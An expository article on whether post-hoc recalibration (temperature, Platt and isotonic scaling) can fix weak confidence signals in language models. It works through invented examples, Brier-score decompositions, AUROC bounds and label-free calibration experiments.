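# Whether post-hoc calibration can compensate for weak uncertainty signals in language models

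## Confidence scores, calibration and discrimination

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers read much like its right ones, so people who build on these models look for an uncertainty signal, which is any quantity taken from the model that should vary with how likely its answer is to be correct. A confidence score is an uncertainty signal that gives each answer a single number, with a higher number meaning the answer is more likely to be correct. Confidence scores are usually used for selective prediction, in which an organisation acts on the answers that score above a threshold and either sends the rest to a person or discards them.

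A confidence score can fail in two ways. The scores can be on the wrong scale, so that answers marked 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, or they can be about the same for right and wrong answers. Engineers use post-hoc calibration, or recalibration, to correct the scale. It fits a map from raw scores to probabilities after training and leaves the model unchanged. Whether it also helps when the signal carries little information about correctness is a separate question, and answering it requires some definitions.

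### Where the scores come from

Most scores for language models come from one of four places.

- **Token probabilities.** At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The average log-probability of the tokens it did write serves as a score for the whole answer, although, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out, nothing the model computes along the way is itself the probability that the answer is correct.
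- **A stated number.** The prompt instructs the model to report, say, a figure from 0 to 100 next to its answer. Researchers call this verbalized confidence.
- **Agreement among samples.** The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of samples that match the most common answer. Semantic entropy is a relative of this method that groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread.
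- **A probe.** Researchers train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. The probe of Alves and Vermeersch has 2,305 parameters, on top of a model with two billion.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists a fifth family, in which a separate model predicts correctness from the text of the answer. All five families assign a number to an answer, so the same metrics apply to each.

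### Two properties and three measures

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, a score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

P(answer correct | score = p) = p.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace calibration to meteorology and reprint a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, distinguish between a language model being calibrated about the next token and being calibrated about whether its answer to a question is right. The second sense is the one that matters for selective prediction. Mattei and Loureiro note that models tend to be fairly well calibrated in both senses after their initial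 training on text, but tend to lose this through reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It has nothing to do with whether 0.8 means 80%.

A signal can be poorly calibrated and still discriminate between right and wrong answers, as an invented example shows. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Signal A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Signal B splits the answers into two groups of 500. It gives every answer in the first group 0.99, and 475 of them (95%) are right. It gives every answer in the second group 0.85, and 225 of them (45%) are right. B's raw scores are therefore too high in both groups, by 4 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second.

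The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by their score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · | accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ |,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. With ten equal bins, all of A's answers fall into one, with a gap of 0.9 − 0.7, so its ECE is 0.20. B has gaps of 0.04 and 0.40 over equal halves, which makes 0.22. By this measure B is slightly the worse of the two.

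For discrimination the standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a plainer reading: pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score. Ties count half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻),

where s⁺ is the score of the correct answer and s⁻ that of the incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance. The example has 700 × 300 = 210,000 such pairs. Under A every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Under B the correct answer has the higher score in 475 × 275 = 130,625 pairs, the two tie in 73,750, and in the remaining 5,625 the order is wrong. Counting ties as half gives 167,500 out of 210,000, or about 0.80.

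AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores, so halving all of B's scores leaves it at 0.80. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, since models' stated confidence is often off-scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. However, an operator cannot tell from AUROC where to put a threshold or what error rate to expect above it.

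The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

with cᵢ the score and yᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that on average nobody can beat the true probability by reporting some other number. Raw, A scores 0.25 and B about 0.23. The two signals look close because B's bad scale hides most of its advantage. Statisticians can split the Brier score into a part due to the scale and a part that remains after the scale is right, and the proofs about recalibration rest on that split.

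### Three ways to fit the map

Every recalibration method needs a held-out set of questions that the model did not train on, along with the model's answers, their raw scores, and a mark of right or wrong for each. For language models the marking is often automatic. Alves and Vermeersch, for example, counted an answer to a reading-comprehension question as correct if it contained a reference answer or overlapped with one closely enough. The set must also resemble the questions the system will be given later. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, states the assumption that training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. For the example, suppose the held-out set has the same proportions as the 1,000 questions.

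**Temperature scaling** has one parameter. A classifier, or a language model choosing among options, computes a raw number for each option, its logit, and turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T first:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The procedure is to run the unchanged model over the held-out set, record the logits, and find the T that minimises the average negative log-probability of the right option. That T is then used for all later predictions. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. (The temperature setting in chatbots uses the same formula to control how varied the text is, but that T isn't fitted to labels.) Where a provider returns probabilities but no logits, Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising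 gives the identical result. They also prove that the fitting problem is convex in 1/T, which makes it easy to solve, and that it has a single best value as long as the held-out set contains at least one error. If the set contains no errors, the best T shrinks towards zero and the recalibrated model becomes certain of every answer, which is a risk with small sets.

Dividing by T never changes the order of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same. It may still change which questions receive higher confidence than others. On an image-recognition task with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% by adjusting only T.

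When each answer has only one confidence score, s, the same idea works on its log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)). Signal A's score of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.20 and the target of 0.7 has about 0.85, so dividing by T ≈ 2.6 corrects A's scale exactly. This version fails on signal B because the weaker group's score needs to move from 0.85 to 0.45, and dividing positive log-odds by a positive number can never bring a score below 0.5.

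**Platt scaling** adds an offset. It is a logistic regression with the score as its only input:

q = σ(a·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here z is the logit or the log-odds of the raw score, and the fit chooses the slope a and the offset b that minimise the log-loss on the held-out set. John Platt devised the method for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are distances rather than probabilities, so Silva Filho and colleagues recommend converting a score that already lies between 0 and 1 into log-odds before fitting. For signal B, a slope of about 1.10 and an offset of about −2.11 take 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.45. Two parameters suffice because B has only two values. With a continuous score, the map must follow an S-shaped curve, and some error remains if the true relation has another shape.

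**Isotonic regression** assumes no formula, only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower probability. The algorithm sorts the held-out answers by score, marks each as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and groups answers with the same score into a block. Whenever a block has a lower average than the one below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average of all its outcomes. It repeats this until no such pair remains. The result is a step function with the lowest Brier score that any non-decreasing function can achieve on that held-out set. A new answer gets the probability of the step its score falls on, though some versions interpolate between steps. The function has one step for A, at 0.7, and two for B, at 0.45 and 0.95. The steps cause the drawbacks that Silva Filho and colleagues list. Answers on the same step become indistinguishable even if their raw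 scores differed, and the lowest and highest steps can be exactly 0 or 1, which is more certainty than a finite sample supports.

With a suitable map, the example comes out like this:

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.90 for all 1,000 | 0.99 for 500, 0.85 for 500 |
| ECE before | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Brier score before | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.70 for all 1,000 | 0.95 for 500, 0.45 for 500 |
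| ECE after | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score after | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUROC, before and after | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Answers permitted with a 5% error budget | 0 | 500 |

The last row matters most to an operator. Suppose a company will act on answers without review only if at most 5% of them are wrong. With B, it can release the 500 answers scored 0.95 and expect 25 errors. With A, it can't release any. Every answer has the same score and the same 30% chance of being wrong, so the company can't pick out a safer subset. Recalibrating A would still help a company that could tolerate 10% errors. If it took the raw 0.9 at face value, it would release all 1,000 answers and get 300 wrong. The corrected score prevents that mistake, but it doesn't make any answer usable under the 5% limit.

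### What a low ECE can hide

Both signals end with an ECE of zero, so they would look equally good if only that number were reported. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy is always perfectly calibrated. Xia and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. A score of 0.5 for everything had an ECE of 0.00, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of calibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe using a constant score as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, but one that destroys any ability it had to tell cases apart.

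Real signals come close to this. Alves and Vermeersch compared scores on 10,705 answers from a small open model, about four-fifths of them correct. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, tied for the lowest in the study, but it took only eight distinct values and ranked answers little better than chance. Their probe had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of about 0.88. Resolution, the component of the Brier score that measures how far accuracy differs between score levels, was 0.012 for the stated confidence and 0.064 for the probe. Choosing by ECE would have meant discarding the better signal for a fault that a fitted map can address. The data come from one model and almost entirely from one reading-comprehension dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or datasets. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026)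 reports a similar pattern. Stated, internal and agreement-based signals had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, a spread well within sampling error, while agreement among samples had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. Those pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, which weakens the comparison.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that high accuracy makes it easier for a low calibration error to hide poor discrimination. If a model is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.97 confidence to every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.02, but its scores don't identify any of the errors.

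ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose signal B's raw scores had been 0.80 for the stronger group and 0.60 for the weaker. With ten bins, the groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.15 between score and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.15. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper one, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.70, so the same signal has an ECE of zero. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) replaces the bins with a smoothed estimate. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but a constant score that matches the average accuracy still counts as well calibrated.

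The same weakness distorts comparisons between calibrators. Across nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, none of them on language models, Berta and colleagues found that methods which sort scores into bins did well on ECE but often gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. They therefore rank methods by improvement in Brier score. Many papers on language models now report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

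AUROC also needs careful interpretation, because a score can do well on it without taking the model's answer into account. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that reflected only how hard each question was reached an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would help in deciding which questions to send to a person, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question.

In the 1,000-question example, the fitted maps reduced the calibration error of both signals to zero and left both AUROCs unchanged. But those signals were invented and had only one and two distinct values, so they prove little about real signals, whose scores vary continuously and whose maps are fitted to limited data. The question is therefore whether a map fitted afterwards can repair a confidence score that is on the wrong scale, one that fails to rank right answers above wrong ones, or both.

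## What can be proved about recalibrating a score

Much of the answer can be proved without experiments if the recalibration map takes the score as its only input. With enough labelled answers, such a map can correct the score's scale completely, but it can't add information about which answers are right. The proofs are short, and the oldest come from weather forecasting.

### Splitting the expected loss

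*Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) retells an example by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. In a place where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every morning, while another announces either 100% or 0% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in what DeGroot and Fienberg called refinement.

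The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into a calibration part and a remainder in the early 1970s. DeGroot and Fienberg extended the division to every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events, and Bröcker, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), extended it to proper scores more generally. Machine-learning researchers then adopted it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give a general form that also divides the remainder. They credit Kull and Flach (2015) with discussing how the last part depends on what one can observe.

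The derivation needs five quantities:

- **X** is everything available about an answer, such as the question, the text of the answer and the model's internal activations.
- **S** is the confidence score, which someone computes from X.
- **Y** is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- **C** = P(Y = 1 | S) is the accuracy among all answers with the same score.
- **Q** = P(Y = 1 | X) is the chance that the answer is correct given the whole input.

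The error of the score on one answer is S − Y, and it can be written as a sum of three differences:

S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products all average to zero. Among answers with the same score, S − C is a constant and Q averages to C, so the product of S − C and C − Q averages to zero. Among answers with the same X, both S − C and C − Q are constants and Y averages to Q, so their products with Q − Y vanish as well. The square of Q − Y averages to Q(1 − Q), which is the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability Q. What remains is

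E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The left-hand side is the expected Brier score. The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second is the grouping loss, the average variance of Q among answers that share a score. It arises when answers with the same score have different chances of being correct. The third is the irreducible uncertainty. The grouping loss and irreducible uncertainty add up to the refinement loss, E[C(1 − C)].

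Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the same for any proper loss. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss of someone who reports p when the true chance is q, and let d(p, q) = L(p, q) − L(q, q) be the extra loss from not reporting q. Then

E[loss] = E[d(S, C)] + E[d(C, Q)] + E[L(Q, Q)].

First, the expected loss among answers with score S is L(S, C), which equals d(S, C) + L(C, C) by the definition of d. Second, L is linear in the true chance and C is the average of Q at that score, so L(C, C) is the average of L(C, Q), and therefore of d(C, Q) + L(Q, Q). With the Brier score, d is the squared difference. With the log-loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the grouping loss is the information about correctness that the input provides beyond the score.

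Their smallest example has two equally common kinds of case, one with a 0.9 chance of a positive outcome and one with a 0.1 chance. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, made up of 0.16 grouping loss and 0.09 irreducible uncertainty. The grouping loss is nearly two-thirds of the total and would not show up on a calibration plot.

"Irreducible" means irreducible given X. If X contains both a factual question and the model's answer, and the marking follows fixed rules, then Q is 0 or 1 and the third term is zero. All the loss left after perfect recalibration is then grouping loss. If X contains only the question, and the model samples its answer at random, Q is the model's success rate on that question and the third term can be large. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado handle this by adding levels to the split, so that what counts as noise at one level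 is divided further when more can be observed. A figure for grouping loss therefore means little unless we know what X includes.

### The split applied to signals A and B

Signal A from the 1,000-question example gives every answer a score of 0.9, and 70% of the answers are right. Its calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and its refinement loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Signal B's two groups of 500 count equally, so its calibration error is the average of 0.04² and 0.40², and its refinement loss is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55.

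| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (squared) | 0.0400 | 0.0808 |
| Refinement loss | 0.2100 | 0.1475 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.2500 | 0.2283 |

B has twice the calibration error of A, but perfect recalibration removes all of the error from both, leaving A at 0.21 and B at 0.1475. The difference of 0.0625 is grouping loss, the variance of the two group accuracies, 0.95 and 0.45, around their mean of 0.70. No function of A can recover it, because A assigns both groups the same number, and any function of A does too.

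A's total grouping loss may be larger still, because some answers within each group of 500 may be more likely to be correct than others, and B doesn't capture those differences either. But both signals score the same 1,000 answers, so their irreducible uncertainty is the same, and the difference between their refinement losses equals the difference between their grouping losses. This is true of any two signals computed for the same answers. An engineer who recalibrates both well and compares their Brier scores learns which one discards more information, and how much more, without knowing Q.

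The older form of the split expresses the Brier score as the uncertainty of the overall accuracy, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, minus the resolution plus the calibration error. The resolution is 0 for A and 0.0625 for B. Given the resolutions that Alves and Vermeersch measured, their probe's Brier score would still be about 0.05 better than that of stated confidence after perfect recalibration of both.

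### The best function of a score

Recalibration replaces S with g(S) for some function g. The same expansion as before, stopped one step earlier, gives

E[(g(S) − Y)²] = E[(g(S) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The function g appears only in the first term on the right, which is never negative and is zero when g(S) = C. So the best map assigns to each score the accuracy of the answers with that score, and the lowest Brier score any map can reach is the refinement loss of the raw score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado state the result for every proper loss, with d(g(S), C) as the extra loss from using a different map.

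The result covers every function of the score, smooth or stepped, increasing or not, including any neural network whose only input is S. A more flexible calibrator can get closer to C but can't improve on it.

However, if g sends two different scores to the same value, the new score distinguishes fewer answers than the old one, and its grouping loss rises or stays the same. Mapping both of B's values to 0.70 gives a perfectly calibrated score with a Brier score of 0.21, the same as A's. The map removes B's calibration error of 0.0808 and adds 0.0625 of grouping loss, so the Brier score improves by 0.0183, but the new score no longer distinguishes between any of B's answers. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) proves for neural networks that, under any proper score, further processing of a signal can preserve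 or lose information about the outcome but can't create any.

Masnadi-Shirazi reaches a seemingly different conclusion because he requires that different observations always lead to different forecasts. Such forecasts keep all the information in the input, so C equals Q and the grouping loss is zero. Under this assumption, he argues, refinement depends only on the data and not on the forecaster's skill, so the best anyone can do with given observations is to be calibrated. Confidence scores for language models don't meet the assumption, since many different answers share one stated confidence, so a calibrated score can still make poor use of the input. His practical advice still applies, which is to improve a calibrated forecaster by using a different kind of evidence.

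### Why increasing maps preserve the ranking

The Brier score measures scale and ranking together. A stronger result holds for ranking alone. It applies to every strictly increasing map, meaning one that always turns a higher raw score into a higher mapped score.

AUROC is computed from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the correct answer has the higher raw score, it also has the higher mapped score. Pairs in the wrong order stay in the wrong order, and tied pairs stay tied. The number of pairs in each of these three groups doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either.

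The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among released answers against the share of answers released. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that recalibrating scores with an order-preserving map doesn't change this curve. Because the map preserves order, any threshold on the recalibrated scores releases exactly the same answers as some threshold on the raw scores, and vice versa. Coverage and error rate depend only on which answers are released, so the same combinations of the two are available before and after recalibration. If no threshold on the raw score meets a given error budget, no threshold on the recalibrated score will.

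Calibration lets the operator choose a threshold based on the accuracy it wants. With B's raw scores, the company in the example would have to find out by trial that the threshold belongs somewhere between 0.85 and 0.99. With a perfectly calibrated score, it can set the threshold at 0.95 and expect at least 95% of the released answers to be right, since every group of answers scoring 0.95 or more has an accuracy of at least 0.95.

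Temperature scaling of a single confidence score is strictly increasing at every temperature, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever the fitted slope is positive. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it may merge them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that if a map never reverses two scores, every set an operator can select by thresholding the new scores could already be selected by thresholding the old ones. The converse fails when scores merge, because a threshold can no longer separate them. Merging also turns ordered pairs into ties, which count half, so the AUROC can move slightly up or down. These theorems don't cover temperature scaling over three or more answer options, because the new top probability depends on all the logits and not only on the old top probability.

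### How information limits the AUROC

An increasing map leaves the AUROC where it was, but that alone doesn't show how high the AUROC could have been. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, derive a limit from the mutual information between the score and correctness. Mutual information, written I, measures how much learning the score reduces one's uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Its unit here is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. A score that completely determined the outcome would carry 0.69 nats if half the answers were correct. The bound is

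|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) ),

where p is the share of correct answers.

The proof uses the total variation distance δ between the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Srey and colleagues write the AUROC as an average, over the scores of correct answers, of the share of incorrect answers with a lower score. Replacing that share with the share of correct answers that score lower gives ½. The two shares never differ by more than δ, so their averages don't either, and |AUROC − ½| ≤ δ.

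The other half of the proof connects δ to I. Mutual information is the weighted average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, each between one of the two score distributions and the mixture of both. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that such a divergence is at least twice the square of the corresponding total variation distance. The distance to the mixture is (1 − p)δ for the correct answers and pδ for the incorrect ones. Adding the two parts with their weights gives

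I ≥ 2p(1 − p)²δ² + 2(1 − p)p²δ² = 2p(1 − p)δ²,

and solving for δ completes the argument.

For a model that is right half the time, a score with I = 0.01 nats can have an AUROC of at most ½ + √0.02, or about 0.64. Signal A carries no information at all, so its AUROC has to be 0.5. (Srey and colleagues assume scores that vary continuously, but the steps also work for scores with ties if ties count half.)

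The bound is useful only for weak signals. At p = 0.5, it allows any AUROC once I reaches 0.125 nats, which is less than a fifth of the maximum. It also loosens as accuracy moves away from one half. At 95% accuracy, the same 0.01 nats would allow an AUROC of up to 0.82. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a score may rank answers much worse than its information permits. For example, if correct answers had middling scores and incorrect ones had very high or very low scores, the score would be highly informative, but its AUROC could be exactly 0.5. Recalibration could use that information only with a map that isn't increasing.

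No map, whatever its shape, can raise I, because a function of the score can't carry more information about correctness than the score does. Srey and colleagues train a small neural network to turn a raw score into a probability of being correct. They expect this method to help mainly with calibration, and write that it can't produce strong discrimination from a score that has no information about correctness.

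They also prove that one popular signal, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, can be arbitrarily uninformative. They construct a model that has one correct and one incorrect response to each question. The two responses are identical up to some token, where the model picks between them with equal probability. For example, when giving a date, it might be equally likely to write the right year or the wrong one. In both responses, the entropy is log 2 at that token and zero at every other token, so no quantity computed from these entropies can separate them. Mixing in a small share of any other model's behaviour adds only a small amount of information. Low entropy therefore doesn't guarantee correctness, but how often real models behave this way has to be measured.

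### A floor under temperature scaling

The limits so far concern discrimination, but temperature scaling can also fail at calibration. Shen considers a model that states a single confidence for each answer, always above 0.5, while its accuracy is below 0.5. Dividing by T can't move a confidence across 0.5, so every rescaled confidence is still above it. The same limit applied to signal B's weaker group.

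It remains to connect this to the ECE, which is an average of absolute gaps. Such an average is at least as large as the absolute value of the average gap, which here is the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy. Hence, for every T,

ECE ≥ mean confidence − accuracy > ½ − accuracy.

A model with 30% accuracy whose confidence is always above 50% will have an ECE above 0.20 at any temperature. Raising the temperature lowers every confidence towards 50%, so the ECE approaches 0.20 without reaching it. This limit applies to several of the small models in Shen's experiments.

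The offset b in Platt scaling removes the floor, because a sufficiently negative b takes the result below 0.5 even when the log-odds are positive. Fitting b also makes the mean fitted confidence exactly equal to the accuracy on the held-out set. At the minimum of the log-loss, the derivative with respect to b is zero, and that derivative is the sum of (fitted probability − outcome) over the held-out answers.

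A score can match the overall accuracy on average without being calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this match global balance, and point out that adjusting an intercept can achieve it without making the score correct at each level. Platt scaling can always reduce the ECE to zero by setting the slope a to zero and the intercept b to the log-odds of the overall accuracy, but then every answer gets the same score. With a positive slope, it keeps the ranking but may leave some calibration error.

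The floor applies to confidence expressed as one number. When a model chooses among several options and the engineer has a logit for each, a high temperature moves the top probability towards one divided by the number of options. With four options it can fall almost to 0.25, so the proof no longer applies. Lowering the floor, whether through an offset or more options, improves only the scale of the scores. Shen's ranking theorem implies that a Platt map with a positive slope gives the same risk-coverage curve as temperature scaling.

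### The cost of ranking errors in selective prediction

Grouping loss is measured in squared error, but operators usually think in terms of accuracy at a given workload. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the accuracy of a real selective classifier with that of an ideal one that accepts all of its correct predictions first. The paper attributes the gap to several sources, including label noise, a model too weak for the task, and ranking errors, which have a separate term.

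Fix a coverage c, the share of answers that the operator wants to release. Let A(c) be the answers that the confidence score selects, and A*(c) the same share of answers selected by their true chance of being correct, Q. The ranking term is

ε_rank(c) = E[Q | A*(c)] − E[Q | A(c)].

It is the accuracy an operator loses by choosing the wrong answers to release, with the model and the number of released answers held fixed. It can't be negative, because A*(c) contains the answers with the highest Q.

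In the example, suppose Q is the same for all answers within each group of 500, and the company wants to release half of all answers. The best half has an accuracy of 0.95. Signal B selects exactly that half, so its ranking term is zero. Signal A does not distinguish between answers, so using it amounts to releasing a random half, which has an accuracy of 0.70 and gives a ranking term of 0.25. Recalibrating A's score from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves the term at 0.25. At full coverage, the term is zero for every signal because all answers are released.

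A strictly increasing map doesn't change A(c), and A*(c) doesn't depend on the score, so the ranking term can't change. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that closing the gap requires a score that reorders the answers. They recommend methods that bring in more information, such as combining several independently trained models or training an extra component to predict correctness from the model's internal features.

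The ranking term and the grouping loss usually rise and fall together, but they measure different things. Swapping B's two raw values, so that the stronger group had 0.85 and the weaker one 0.99, would not change the grouping loss, because the score would still identify the groups perfectly. But the ranking term at half coverage would be 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, worse than that of a constant. The optimal map C would fix this by reversing the order, which no increasing map can do. No function of the score can recover the grouping loss, while the ranking term also includes mistakes that a map could fix by reordering the scores.

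### What the proofs assume

All of these results treat C as known, which would take unlimited labelled answers. In practice an engineer estimates C, which introduces error. If n labelled answers share a score, the observed share of correct ones has an expected squared error of C(1 − C)/n. For signal A with 50 labelled answers, that is 0.0042, far less than the 0.04 that recalibration removes. But if A's raw score had been within about six percentage points of the true 0.70, a map fitted on 50 answers would on average have made the Brier score worse. Real scores take many values, and each part of the range needs its own labels or an assumption about the shape of the curve.

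Checking the result has the same difficulty, because the average loss is easy to compute but splitting it into calibration error and refinement loss requires an estimate of C. Popordanoska and colleagues show that the two parts are equally hard to estimate, since subtracting either one from the total gives the other. The typical error of their own estimator shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. They also note that sorting scores into fixed bins tends to understate the calibration error.

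With a limited sample, it is possible to guarantee a bound on the error rate above a threshold, though this guarantee doesn't cover the whole map. Shen counts the errors among the held-out answers that pass the threshold and applies the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact binomial bound. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 5% of released answers will be wrong, an operator would need 59 held-out answers above a threshold fixed in advance, all correct. If the operator chose the best of 20 candidate thresholds after looking at the labels, Shen's correction for that choice would raise the number to 117. The correction works because a strictly increasing map leaves the candidate sets unchanged. It doesn't carry over to isotonic regression, whose steps depend on the labels.

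The proofs also assume that the questions in use come from the same distribution as the held-out set. C depends on the mix of answers that receive each score, and that mix can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose harder questions become more common, so 80% of answers belong to B's weaker group instead of half. Overall accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.55, which makes A's recalibrated score of 0.70 15 points too high. B's recalibrated scores of 0.95 and 0.45 are still correct because accuracy within each group hasn't changed. A large grouping loss therefore makes a score harder to keep calibrated, as well as less useful for choosing answers. Even B would need new labels if accuracy within the groups changed, for example after a model update.

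Finally, the map uses only the score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado conclude that reducing grouping loss requires a different score that retains more of the input. Papers sometimes use "calibrator" for a component that also uses the question, the model's activations or a second uncertainty signal. Srey and colleagues feed two scores into one small network so that each can supply information the other lacks. The limits proved for a single score don't apply to this network, and the relevant C is the accuracy given both scores.

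## Experiments that change only the calibrator

The proofs set limits on what a calibration map can do, but they don't show how miscalibrated real scores are or how well those scores rank answers. Researchers measure both by keeping the model and its scoring method fixed, fitting one or more maps to the same labelled answers, and comparing the results on new questions.

### Repairing the scale after post-training

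Recalibration helps most when a model's probabilities rank its answers well but run too high. Post-training, which teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, can cause this. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and looked miscalibrated after it, but that dividing their scores by a single number, called the temperature, largely corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same loss of calibration in GPT-4. If a single temperature corrects the scores, post-training must have inflated them fairly evenly.

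Fitting that number normally takes labelled questions, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, avoid the labels by using the pre-trained model's confidence as the target. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment or DACA, has four steps:

1. Give the pre-trained and the post-trained model the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions, and record the probability that each assigns to each option.
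2. Discard every question on which the two models favour different options.
3. On the remaining questions, find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Use that temperature for all later questions.

The second step is there because the pre-trained model's confidence describes its own answer. Suppose the post-trained model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" at 0.95, and the pre-trained model gives "yes" only 0.3. No temperature can bring 0.95 below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature. Questions like this pull the fitted temperature up until the post-trained model becomes underconfident. (Luo and colleagues state the same result for any number of options. With three or more it can fail, for instance when both models rule out the same option.)

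They tested DACA on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, with a separate temperature for each subject. The ECE, averaged over subjects, came out as follows:

| Post-trained model | Raw | Temperature fitted to labels | DACA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

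DACA matched the labelled fit, although the labelled fit used only a small validation set per subject. OpenAI doesn't publish a pre-trained version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues substituted small open models. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best-calibrated substitute gave the lowest figure. The method therefore depends on a pre-trained model that is well calibrated on the questions at hand, which an operator without labels cannot check.

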